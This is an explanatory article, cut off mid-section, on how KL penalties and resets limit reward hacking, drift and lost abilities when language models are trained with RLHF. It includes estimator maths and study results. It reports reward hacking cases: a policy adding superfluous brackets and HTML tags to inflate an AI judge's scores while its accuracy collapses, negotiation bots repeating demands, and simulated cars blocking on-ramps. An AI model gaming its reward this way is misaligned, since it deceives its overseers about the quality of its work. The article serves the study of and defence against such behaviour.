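# KL penalties and resets as ways to limit reward hacking and drift in reinforcement learning of language models

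## What goes wrong when a language model is trained on an imperfect reward?

KL penalties and resets are ways to control how far a language model moves from its starting point during reinforcement learning. The model produces answers, receives a score for each one, and shifts towards the kind of answer that scored well. The scores never perfectly measure what the developers want. With enough training, a model tends to produce bad answers that score well, and it can lose abilities it had at the start along the way. A KL penalty lowers the score as the model moves away from a reference copy. A reset overwrites the weights (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network) of one of the models involved, and its effect depends heavily on which one.

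### How the training works

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and therefore to any whole response. In pretraining, developers adjust the model's weights until it predicts the next token well across a huge body of text. The resulting model can continue almost any document but follows instructions poorly.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes the best-known recipe for the later stages, which OpenAI used to train InstructGPT. About 40 contractors wrote examples of good answers, and the researchers continued training GPT-3 on them, a step called supervised fine-tuning. The contractors then ranked sets of four to nine responses to the same prompt, and the researchers trained a second network, the reward model, to predict which response a person would prefer. In the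 last stage, the fine-tuned model answered prompts from a pool of 31,000 with no human labels, and the reward model scored the answers. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

A reward model outputs one number, $r(x,y)$, for a prompt $x$ and a response $y$. The usual assumption is that the gap between two such numbers fixes the odds of a preference:

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))}}$$

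A response that scores one point higher should therefore win about 73% of comparisons. In a test by Ouyang and colleagues, reward models correctly predicted 69.6% of the choices made by contractors outside their training data. This was close to the rate at which the contractors agreed with each other, about 73%, but it still leaves many errors. Most of the comparisons also used responses from the supervised model, so the reward model is extrapolating once reinforcement learning produces responses of a different kind.

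Researchers call the model in training the policy. Policy-gradient algorithms sample responses from it and change its weights in the direction

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[(R(x,y)-b(x))\,\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)\big]$$

where $\pi$ is the policy, $R$ is the reward and $b(x)$ is a baseline, roughly the reward to expect on that prompt. Responses that beat the baseline become more probable and the others less so. PPO (proximal policy optimisation) takes its baseline from a critic, an extra network that predicts the reward, and restrains how fast the policy changes from one update to the next. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which Shao and colleagues (2024) introduced in *DeepSeekMath*, drops the critic. It samples a group of responses to the same prompt and takes the baseline from their scores. Suppose one of four answers to a maths problem is right and earns 1, while the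 rest earn 0. The average is 0.25, so the right answer gets a push of +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25, before any rescaling. In both algorithms $R$ is the only information about quality, and whatever raises it becomes more probable.

### Proxy reward and reward hacking

Training maximises a score, called the proxy reward, that stands in for what the designers want, called the true reward. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, count reward models, rule-based checks and language-model judges as proxies. A rule-based check might compare the final answer with a known solution, and rewards that can be checked this way are called verifiable rewards. A judge is a second language model instructed to grade the response.

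Reward hacking means gaining proxy reward in ways that do not raise true reward, or that lower it. Ackermann and colleagues showed this clearly with small Qwen 2.5 models and GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. A judge model with the correct answer in its prompt graded each response from 1 to 5. Without any restraint on training, the policy began to add superfluous brackets and new HTML tags, and the judge's scores rose sharply while real accuracy peaked early. In the run with a 1.5-billion-parameter policy, accuracy fell from 37.5% before training to 1.9% at the end.

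Harm caused by too much training against a learned reward is usually called overoptimisation. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines it strictly, as a regime in which more proxy reward strictly lowers true reward. Unlike an overfitted model, which does badly on new examples by the same measure it was trained on, an overoptimised policy may keep scoring well on new prompts because the measure no longer reflects quality.

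Studying this requires some access to true reward, and human judgements are expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, therefore used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. They trained smaller proxy reward models on 100,000 pairs of responses labelled by the gold model, then tracked both the proxy and gold scores as they trained the language model. Much of the later evidence uses this design, so it measures agreement with a gold model, which is only a substitute for human preference.

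### Drift and lost abilities

Drift is movement of the policy away from the starting model. In the most famous case, described in *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) trained agents at Facebook to negotiate. Two agents had to divide a few books, hats and balls. Each had its own hidden values for the items, worth 10 points in total, and both got nothing if they failed to agree. The agents first learned English from 5,808 human negotiations and then practised for points. When the researchers updated both agents during practice, the language diverged from English. A transcript in Language Log's *balls have zero to me to me to me to me* (2017), taken from The Atlantic, shows one bot repeating that line with small variations. Some such conversations still ended in a deal. Points depended only on the deal, so two agents that changed together could settle on any code that worked.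 The researchers stopped the chats because they wanted bots that could talk to people, The Independent reported, and press accounts of a panicked shutdown were wrong.

A third problem is the loss of earlier abilities, which Ouyang and colleagues called an "alignment tax". After PPO training, their models did worse than GPT-3 on the reading-comprehension tests SQuAD and DROP, the sentence-completion test HellaSwag, and French-to-English translation.

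*Language Model Alignment with Elastic Reset* (Noukhovitch, Lavoie et al., 2023) treats reward hacking, alignment tax and language drift as names for one phenomenon. They often occur together, but the experiments show that they can also occur separately, and a remedy for one may not fix the others.

Drift can come with a real gain on the task. Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019), in *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, chained two translation models, French to English and English to German, and rewarded the first for the quality of the final German. The German score rose from 16.3 to 24.5 on BLEU, a standard measure of overlap with reference translations, while the score for the intermediate English fell from 27.2 to 12.4. For users who need only the German, this is a better system and involves no reward hacking. The reward is incomplete if they also need to read the English.

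In the negotiation study, by contrast, there was reward hacking with little drift. To preserve the English, Lewis and colleagues froze one agent and mixed in regular updates on human dialogues. With these measures, perplexity on human dialogues, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, rose only from 5.47 to 5.86. Reinforcement learning raised the average score against the simulated partner from 5.4 to 7.1, but the score against people fell from 4.7 to 4.3. The goal-trained agents tended to rephrase the same demand turn after turn. This worked on the simulated partner, but people walked away, and the share of negotiations with people that ended in agreement dropped from 76.5% to 67.3%.

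A model can also lose abilities without hacking its reward. OpenAI's contractors clearly preferred the PPO models to GPT-3, even though the PPO models had lost some abilities. Reinforcement learning does not always cause such losses. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter model with GRPO on maths, science questions and tool use, without a KL penalty, and its scores on earlier benchmarks barely changed.

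Still, large movement can be a warning sign. *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Deng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared the weight updates of runs that hacked with those of clean runs, and found that the direction of the updates changed substantially more in the hacking runs. This finding is about the path through weight space, which is different from the distance between the models' outputs.

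### How to measure drift

The standard measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. Take responses from the policy, compare the probability that the policy gives each one with the probability under the reference model, and average the logarithm of the ratio:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

Suppose a prompt allows only two responses, "yes" and "no". The reference model gives each a probability of 0.5, and after training the policy outputs "yes" with probability 0.9. The KL divergence of the policy from the reference model is $0.9\ln(0.9/0.5)+0.1\ln(0.1/0.5)$, or about 0.37 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. It would be zero if the two models gave the same probabilities.

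Swapping the two models changes the KL divergence, so it is not a true distance. In the example, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$ is about 0.51. As the policy approached certainty of "yes", this value would grow without limit, while $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$ would level off at about 0.69. KL penalties normally use $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$, which is large when the policy favours responses that were improbable under the reference. The reverse, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$, is large when the policy rarely gives responses that the reference would give.

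The KL divergence between the policy and the starting model can't be computed exactly in practice, because that would require summing over all possible responses. Lambert explains in *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets* that practitioners instead sample responses from the policy, compute the log-probability of the same tokens under both models, and subtract. Choosing the best of 1,000 samples from the starting model corresponds to a KL divergence of roughly 6 nats.

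KL divergence rises with any change to the policy, harmful or not. Gao and colleagues note that some policy changes raise the divergence without affecting either the proxy or the gold reward, while a small, targeted change can alter behaviour a great deal at low divergence. They also found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-*n* sampling for a comparable amount of optimisation, and they advise against using KL divergence to compare different kinds of algorithm.

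Estimates of how well KL divergence predicts lost abilities differ. Shenfeld and colleagues measured $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$ on the new task and fitted a curve that explained 96% of the variation in forgetting for a toy network trained on images of digits and clothing, but 71% for language models. Lambert's lecture gives the 96% figure without mentioning the toy setting. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) found a correlation of only 0.52 across their models, methods and datasets, which corresponds to about 27% of the variation. KL divergence is therefore a useful indicator of forgetting but a poor substitute for testing the abilities themselves.

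Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token. A perplexity of 5 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among five equally likely tokens. Some researchers measure the trained policy's perplexity on human text. Others measure how probable the policy's own output is under a separate pretrained language model, as Lazaridou and colleagues (2020) did in *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* to detect broken grammar. This second measure doesn't check whether the output has the right meaning. Lee and colleagues give the example of an agent that should convey "2 elephants and 1 lion" but instead sends a fluent sentence about democracy.

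Held-out benchmarks test abilities directly and can reveal damage that barely changes perplexity. Noukhovitch and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model with PPO to answer technical questions. Its perplexity on the question-and-answer data rose only slightly, from 4.43 to 4.62, but its first-attempt success rate on the programming test HumanEval fell from 11.0% to 7.8%, a loss of more than a quarter. However, benchmarks can't detect the loss of abilities that nobody thought to test.

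### Why one final score cannot rank two methods

Noukhovitch and colleagues repeated the French–English–German game with newer networks and several remedies for drift. Plain reinforcement learning finished with 33.2 BLEU in German and 29.6 in English. Adding a KL penalty gave the same German score and a slightly better English score of 30.8. Continuing to train on the original French-to-English task instead gave 32.2 in German and 35.2 in English. Which of these two remedies is better depends on the relative importance of the German and English scores.

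Final scores also depend partly on when each run ended, because reward and drift both keep changing during training and researchers usually stop before the drift becomes severe. It is better to compare methods by their reward–drift frontiers. A method's frontier is the best reward it reaches at each level of drift, taken over many checkpoints or settings. A method is better if its frontier is higher at every level of drift, but if the frontiers cross, the choice depends on how much drift the user can accept.

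A policy that hacks its reward model looks excellent on a frontier that has proxy reward as one axis. Noukhovitch and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in their experiments, which score policies with the same reward the policies are trained to optimise. Frontiers that use gold reward avoid most of this problem.

### Four ways to intervene

The word "reset" refers to two operations with opposite effects on drift. Noukhovitch and colleagues use policy resets, which periodically overwrite the policy with a running average of its recent weights and so move it back towards its starting point. Ackermann and colleagues use reference resets, which periodically overwrite the reference model with the current policy. A reference reset leaves the policy unchanged but reduces its measured distance from the reference to zero, so the policy can then move further from the original model before the penalty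 becomes large again.

| Operation | What changes | Effect on drift from the starting model |
|---|---|---|
| Penalise distance | The training objective, which loses points as KL divergence from the reference grows | Reduces it |
| Pull the policy back (policy reset) | The policy's weights, which return to an earlier or averaged state | Reduces it |
| Move the reference forward (reference reset) | The reference model, which becomes a recent copy of the policy | Permits more of it |
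| Average weights | The policy's weights, which become a blend of several models or of the policy and its starting point | Usually reduces it, most directly when the starting model is part of the blend |

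## How does a KL penalty keep a model near its starting point?

A KL penalty changes what training maximises. Instead of the proxy reward $r$ alone, the policy maximises

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

The penalty strength β is the number of reward points subtracted for each nat of divergence from the reference model. At β = 0.1, a change that takes the policy 5 nats further from the reference model raises the penalized reward only if it adds more than half a point of proxy reward. The reference model is usually a frozen copy of the policy from before reinforcement learning, so the penalty starts at zero and grows as the policy moves away from it.

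### Where the penalty came from

The idea comes from KL control, a branch of control theory in which an agent maximises a reward while staying close to a given prior policy. Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) applied it to neural networks that generate sequences in *Sequence Tutor*. They trained a small network on 30,000 songs to predict the next note of a melody, kept a frozen copy as the prior, then rewarded the network for following rules from a composition textbook. The share of notes in overlong repetitions, the network's worst problem, fell from 63% to almost zero.

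A run with the same rewards but no frozen copy lost what the network had learned from the songs. Its notes ended up with an average log-probability of −3.65 under the original network, or a probability of about 0.026 per note, which is no better than a random choice among the 38 options. All three variants that used the frozen copy stayed closer to the original.

A KL penalty does little to discourage an exploit that the reference model often produces. This weakness already appeared in the second test in *Sequence Tutor*, where the model had to write chemical formulas for drug-like molecules. The model could exploit the reward by repeating a one-letter molecule or writing long chains of carbon, so the researchers had to add explicit deductions for both. Even then, the trained model preferred simple, carbon-heavy molecules, and its average score for drug-likeness fell from 0.678 to 0.417 while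 the other scores improved. Jaques and colleagues point out that carbon was highly probable under the original network.

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied the method to pretrained language models, using the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. They gave three reasons for the penalty. It keeps the outputs varied and keeps the policy in the range where the reward model's scores are valid. In their writing tasks, the human labellers judged only style, so the penalty was also needed to keep the text coherent and on topic.

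### Adjusting β during training

Runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different divergences, which made them hard to compare. For some experiments Ziegler and colleagues therefore chose a target divergence and let a simple controller adjust β after each update:

$$\beta_{t+1}=(1+0.1\,e_t)\,\beta_t,\qquad e_t=\frac{D_t}{D_{\text{target}}}-1\ \text{ (cut off at }\pm 0.2)$$

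Here $D_t$ is the policy's current divergence from the reference model. Suppose the target is 6 nats and the policy is at 9. The relative error is 0.5, the cut-off reduces it to 0.2, and β rises by 2%, the most it can rise in one update. Doubling β therefore takes at least about 35 updates. The team set targets of 6 nats for vivid description and 10 nats for cheerful text, and fixed β at 0.1 and 0.03 for two summarisation tasks.

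An adaptive KL controller can react too late. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023) reports a PPO run with adaptive control in which the reward started to fall midway through training. The policy had moved so far from its starting point that the penalty term dominated the reward. Without KL control, PPO reached a higher reward but with much higher divergence.

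Practice has since moved back towards fixed values of β. According to Lambert's *Lecture 10*, an early variant of PPO doubled or halved β to keep the KL divergence near a target, whereas most recent recipes use a small constant β, and many for verifiable rewards have no KL term. Adaptive controllers are still available in software, such as PyTorch's *AdaptiveKLController*, and researchers still design new ones for unusual rewards. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes a method that rewards a student model with the change in log-probabilities between two versions of a teacher. The scale of that reward varies between pairs of models, so no single coefficient suits them all. The method's controller therefore adjusts the coefficient using the sign of the average reward, without a target divergence.

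### The best policy under the penalty

The penalised objective has an exact solution, which shows what a given β allows. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derives it in a few steps. Dividing the objective by −β turns the maximisation into a minimisation of

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}-\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right]$$

Now define a new distribution that multiplies each reference probability by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and rescales the results so that they sum to 1:

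$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}{Z(x)},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_{y'}e^{r(x,y')/\beta}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y'\mid x)$$

Substituting this into the previous expression and multiplying back by −β gives

$$J(\pi)=\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The first term does not depend on the policy. The second is zero when the policy equals $\pi^*$ and negative otherwise, so $\pi^*$ is the optimum.

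For any two responses $a$ and $b$, the formula implies

$$\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b)}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(a)-r(b)}{\beta}\right)$$

Two responses with equal rewards therefore keep their original probability ratio, which is why the penalty preserves variety. Only the ratio of reward to β matters, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. Values of β from different papers are comparable only if the rewards have the same scale. Ziegler and colleagues rescaled their reward model to have mean 0 and variance 1 on the reference model's own outputs, which makes values of β more comparable.

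A training run may stop well short of this optimum. For a task with a known reward, Ziegler and colleagues estimated the optimum by drawing many samples from the reference model and reweighting them. After 2 million training episodes, their policies still earned clearly less reward than the optimum at the same divergence, though longer training closed most of the gap. A value of β may therefore look safe in a run that stops early but permit reward hacking if training continues.

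### An example with one exploit

Suppose that a prompt has only three possible responses. The reference model gives an adequate answer with probability 0.70, a better answer with probability 0.299 and an exploit with probability 0.001. Their proxy rewards are 1, 2 and 5, and their true rewards are 1, 2 and 0. The formula gives the following optimal policies:

| Policy | Adequate answer | Better answer | Exploit | Expected proxy reward | Expected true reward | KL divergence (nats) |
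|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 70.0% | 29.9% | 0.1% | 1.30 | 1.30 | 0 |
| β = 2 | 58.3% | 41.1% | 0.6% | 1.44 | 1.40 | 0.04 |
| β = 1 | 44.7% | 51.9% | 3.5% | 1.66 | 1.48 | 0.21 |
| β = 0.5 | 11.9% | 37.5% | 50.6% | 3.40 | 0.87 | 3.03 |

Weakening the penalty from 2 to 1 helps because most of the probability that moves goes to the better answer. Weakening it again to 0.5 makes the policy worse than the reference model. Proxy reward rises throughout, so it can't be used to detect the decline.

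The collapse is abrupt because β appears in an exponent. The exploit becomes more probable than the better answer when β falls below about 0.53. Below that value, its 3-point lead in proxy reward exceeds β times the logarithm of the ratio of their reference probabilities, $\ln(0.299/0.001)\approx 5.7$. If the exploit had been a thousand times rarer in the reference model, its share at β = 0.5 would have been only about 0.1%. The penalty works best against exploits that the reference model almost never produces and that earn only a little extra proxy reward.

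The penalty also limits improvement. A policy that always gave the better answer would have a true reward of 2. The highest true reward for any β here is about 1.49, near β = 0.9, so the policy gets roughly a quarter of the possible gain.

### The Bayesian reading

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) also interprets the optimum as a Bayesian posterior. Bayes' rule multiplies a prior probability by the likelihood of some evidence and rescales the result to obtain a posterior. The formula for $\pi^*$ has the same form, with the reference model as the prior, $\exp(r/\beta)$ as the likelihood and the ideal aligned model as the posterior. Training minimises $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$, which makes it a form of variational inference, where statisticians approximate a posterior they can't compute with the closest one they can compute.

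Korbak and colleagues argue that maximising reward alone is a poor goal for a language model because it leads to "distribution collapse". If one response scores highest, the optimal policy gives it all the probability, even if a thousand others are nearly as good. With a KL penalty as part of the goal, the target is a full distribution that retains what the reference model learned about language.

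In this Bayesian reading, halving β squares the likelihood, as if the same evidence had arrived twice. If the reward model is accurate, the only result is overconfidence. In the example above, the evidence about the exploit is false, and counting it twice raises the exploit's share from 3.5% to 51%. Bayes' rule does not correct a wrong likelihood, and a prior can only delay its effect.

Separating the target from the training algorithm also makes other algorithms possible. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) gives the gradient for a method that minimises the divergence in the opposite direction, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,\pi)$, from a target distribution $p$:

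$$\nabla D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,\pi)=-\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{p(y)}{\pi(y)}\,\nabla\log\pi(y)\right]$$

GRPO's standard penalty turns out to have a gradient of this form, with the reference model in place of $p$.

### In the reward or in the loss

Training code estimates the KL divergence from sampled responses, and programmers have two places to put the estimate.

In the PPO recipe of Ziegler and colleagues, which OpenAI also used for InstructGPT, the penalty goes into the reward:

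$$R(x,y)=r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

The algorithm treats $R$ as an ordinary score. A response that has become much more probable than under the reference model gets a lower score, and the policy gradient pushes its probability back down. GRPO leaves the reward unchanged and instead adds an estimate of the KL divergence to the loss, the function that the software minimises by differentiation.

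The two placements look equivalent, but they produce different gradients. The KL divergence depends on the policy in two ways, because the policy determines both the log-ratio of each response and how often each response occurs. For an estimator $k$ whose average equals the KL divergence, the correct gradient therefore has two parts:

$$\nabla D_{\mathrm{KL}}=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\nabla k(y)\big]+\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[k(y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y)\big]$$

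A penalty in the loss supplies only the first part of the gradient, because automatic differentiation does not account for how the policy affects which responses it samples. A penalty in the reward supplies only the second part, which comes from that effect.

### Three estimators and their gradients

Three estimators are in common use, all from an informal note by John Schulman, one of the creators of PPO. With $w=\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)/\pi(y\mid x)$, they are

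$$k_1=-\log w,\qquad k_2=\tfrac12(\log w)^2,\qquad k_3=w-1-\log w$$

The estimator $k_1$ is the log-ratio. Its average is correct, but single samples can be negative even though a KL divergence never is. Adding $w-1$ to $k_1$ gives $k_3$. Because $w-1$ averages to zero, $k_3$ also has the correct average. It is never negative, and it usually varies less than $k_1$ when the two models are close. The average of $k_2$ is slightly wrong.

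The earlier yes-or-no prompt shows the differences. The reference model gives "yes" a probability of 0.5 and the policy gives it 0.9, so the true KL divergence is 0.368. Its slope, the rate at which it rises with the probability of "yes", is 2.20. A correct penalty should reproduce this slope, because training uses only the slope and not the value.

| Estimator | Value for "yes" | Value for "no" | Average (should be 0.368) | Slope in the loss (should be 2.20) | Slope in the reward (should be 2.20) |
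|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $k_1$ | 0.588 | −1.609 | 0.368 | 0 | 2.20 |
| $k_2$ | 0.173 | 1.295 | 0.285 | 2.20 | −1.12 |
| $k_3$ | 0.143 | 2.391 | 0.368 | 4.44 | −2.25 |

Of the six combinations, only $k_1$ in the reward and $k_2$ in the loss give the right gradient. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) proved in *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* that these two have the same expected gradient when the samples come from the current policy. $k_2$ is therefore the only one of the three estimators that gives the right gradient in the loss, even though it is also the only one with the wrong average.

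Putting $k_1$ in the loss applies no penalty. The reference model's log-probability is a constant, so it disappears on differentiation, and the remaining gradient averages to zero. Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter maths model this way, and its training curves were almost indistinguishable from those of a run without a penalty. When Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) tested larger Qwen and Llama models in *A Comedy of Estimators*, several runs became unstable. Both results fit the theory, since a term that averages to zero applies no penalty but still adds noise.

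With $k_3$ in the reward, the slope has the wrong sign. The policy above already produces "no" too rarely, but "no" receives the larger deduction (2.391 against 0.143), so training makes it even rarer. Shah and colleagues found that putting $k_3$ in the reward led to partial or complete collapse at every β they tried.

### Why GRPO's penalty pulls in a different direction

GRPO puts $k_3$ in the loss. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, worked out what this does. Differentiating $-\log w$ contributes nothing on average, as with $k_1$, so the entire effect comes from the added $w$:

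$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[\nabla k_3]=-\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[w\,\nabla\log\pi(y)\big]=\nabla D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$$

This is the gradient of the KL divergence with the two models swapped. Most of the literature calls the swapped version, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$, the forward KL and the intended penalty, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$, the reverse KL, although Tang and Munos call the swapped version "reverse". They regard the swap as a bug. The $w-1$ term was only meant to reduce noise. Multiplying it by any constant would leave the estimate's average unchanged but rescale the actual penalty.

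The swap matters for reward hacking because the forward KL penalizes new behaviour only indirectly, through the probability that behaviour takes away from responses the reference model would give. Liu and colleagues compare the coefficients of $\nabla\log\pi$. When a response has become far more probable than under the reference model, the correct coefficient, $-\log w$, keeps growing, while the one from $k_3$, $1-w$, never exceeds 1. When a response has become far less probable, $1-w$ can be very large in magnitude and cause very large updates.

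Tang and Munos also give the optimal policy under a forward KL penalty:

$$\pi(y)=\frac{\beta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\lambda-r(y)}$$

Here λ is the number that makes the probabilities sum to 1. For the three responses above, this formula gives the exploit a probability of 45% at β = 2, 73% at β = 1 and 86% at β = 0.5, compared with 0.6%, 3.5% and 51% under the correct penalty. A forward KL penalty would need a β of about 3.6 to hold the exploit at 3.5%.

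That calculation exaggerates the danger for typical runs, because it treats each response as a single choice and assumes that training reaches the optimum. The two divergences are nearly equal while the policy is close to the reference model. When Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on maths problems, $k_3$ in the loss and the correct gradient produced similar reward at each level of divergence. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one, a case with a large divergence. The correct gradient steadily reduced the KL divergence between the models, but the $k_3$ loss made little progress. They suspect that the two methods would also differ in long reinforcement learning runs, where the policy moves far from the reference model, but they did not test this.

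Other comparisons favour the correct gradient even in ordinary runs. Shah and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on maths problems with β = 0.05. Its scores with $k_1$ in the reward were on average 6% higher, in relative terms, on maths tests than with $k_3$ in the loss, and 19% higher on college physics, chemistry and biology. Llama-3.1-8B scored 16% higher on maths and 4% higher on the sciences. In Liu and colleagues' GRPO experiments, $k_2$ in the loss kept the policy closer to the reference model than $k_3$ did at the same β, with steadier rewards. None of these experiments used a learned reward model, so they give little evidence of how much more hacking the $k_3$ loss permits.

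In *EMA Policy Gradient*, Zhang and Ba (2026) restore the missing part of the gradient by multiplying $k_3$ by the ratio of the policy's probability to a frozen copy of it. This ratio always equals 1, so the value of $k_3$ stays the same, but differentiating the ratio adds the missing part. In the yes-or-no case, the two parts are 4.44 and −2.25, which add up to the correct 2.20, apart from rounding error.

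All of this assumes that the responses come from the current policy. To save time, large training systems often generate responses with a slightly older copy of the policy, in which case none of the combinations is exact. The standard correction weights each sample by the ratio of its probabilities under the new and old policies. PPO automatically applies this correction to a penalty in the reward, but implementations with a penalty in the loss commonly omit it, according to Liu and colleagues.

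### Whole responses or single tokens

A response may contain thousands of tokens, and its log-ratio is the sum of the log-ratios of its tokens. Write $\rho_n$ for the log-ratio of token $n$. The gradient of the KL divergence between whole responses is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\sum_n\Big(\sum_{m\ge n}\rho_m\Big)\nabla\log\pi(y_n\mid x,y_{<n})\right]$$

Under a sequence-level penalty, each token is penalized for the divergence of every token after it. A token-level penalty, such as GRPO's, replaces the inner sum with $\rho_n$ alone, or with the corresponding $k_3$ term. If an exploit begins with a harmless phrase and continues with text that the reference model would almost never write, a sequence-level penalty discourages the opening phrase because that text follows it, while a token-level penalty acts only on the unlikely tokens themselves.

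Tang and Munos say that token-level losses give a partial gradient at best. In their imitation test, sequence-level losses reduced the KL divergence faster than the best token-level loss, especially with techniques to reduce noise.

Zhang and Ba still recommend token-level penalties for models that reason at length or use tools. Because sequences are long and rewards are reliable in these settings, they see little benefit in penalizing an early token for divergence at later ones. Their evidence includes a method with a sequence-level penalty that answered 10.6% of search-based questions correctly, against 31.2% for GRPO, but that method also used a moving reference model, so the gap can't be attributed to the penalty alone. Shah and colleagues found that a sequence-level penalty, $k_1$ in the reward, beat the token-level $k_3$ loss. Response length may explain the disagreement, since their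 main runs limited responses to 1,024 tokens, but neither team varied length while holding the rest of the method fixed.

The practical advantage of a token-level penalty is that the software can calculate the exact KL divergence over the whole vocabulary at each position, which is impossible for whole responses. This takes a lot of memory because modern vocabularies contain roughly 130,000 to 260,000 tokens. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens and two bytes per number, a 4,096-token response takes about 1.2 gigabytes for each model. Zhang and Ba reduce the memory needed by computing the exact terms for only the most probable tokens (32 in their main experiments) and estimating the rest from a sample.

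### What the penalty costs

The reference model has to stay in memory throughout training, which takes 14 gigabytes for a model with 7 billion parameters at two bytes each. It must also process every sampled response. This is much faster than generating the response because it takes one forward pass over the finished text rather than a separate step for each token.

Tuning β, the weight on the KL penalty, can take a lot of compute because each candidate value needs another training run. Ouyang and colleagues report that when OpenAI tuned InstructGPT, human ratings were best at a β of around 0.01 to 0.02 and poor at 0 and 2. The best value depends on the scale of the reward, the length of the run and where the penalty is applied, so a team can't simply copy it from another project.

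The penalty can also lower reward. In Shah and colleagues' maths experiments, lower values of β gave higher scores with both stable combinations, and Liu and colleagues found that a working penalty kept rewards below those of a run without one. However, Zhang and Ba needed a small positive β to keep training from collapsing when they updated all of a model's weights.

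## How much reward hacking does a KL penalty prevent?

A KL penalty of the right strength can prevent most of the damage that a flawed reward model causes. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) trained a language model against a small reward model and used a larger one's score as the true, or "gold", reward. The gold reward fell from 16.4 to 9.2 without a penalty, but rose to 16.8 with the best KL penalty. However, they chose that penalty using the gold reward, and developers who need a proxy can't measure true reward so easily.

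It is less clear that a KL penalty achieves more than stopping the run early. In theory, the penalty can also fail completely if the reward model occasionally gives enormous scores, or if the reference model gives some probability to behaviour that the people it imitates would never show.

### Why staying close should help

A reward model is most reliable for responses like those it was trained on. Laidlaw and colleagues formalise this idea by calling a proxy *r-correlated* if its scores have a correlation $r>0$ with the true reward over the reference policy's behaviour, even if the two differ by any amount elsewhere. They found such a correlation in all five environments they studied, but it broke down in each when they optimised the proxy without restraint.

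One environment simulates motorway traffic with a few self-driving cars. Average speed is a reasonable proxy for short journeys as long as all the cars are driven roughly as people drive. A policy that maximised average speed learned to park the self-driving cars on the on-ramps, so that traffic already on the motorway moved freely while the cars behind them waited indefinitely. Human drivers almost never do this, so a penalty for departing from human driving would be large for this exploit.

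### Gold reward rises and then falls

Gao and colleagues measured how far a policy can move before the proxy's errors outweigh the gains. Their gold reward model had 6 billion parameters, and the proxies ranged from 3 million to 3 billion. Write $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and set the starting model's gold reward to 0. Two simple curves then fit the gold reward:

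$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(a-b\log d)$$

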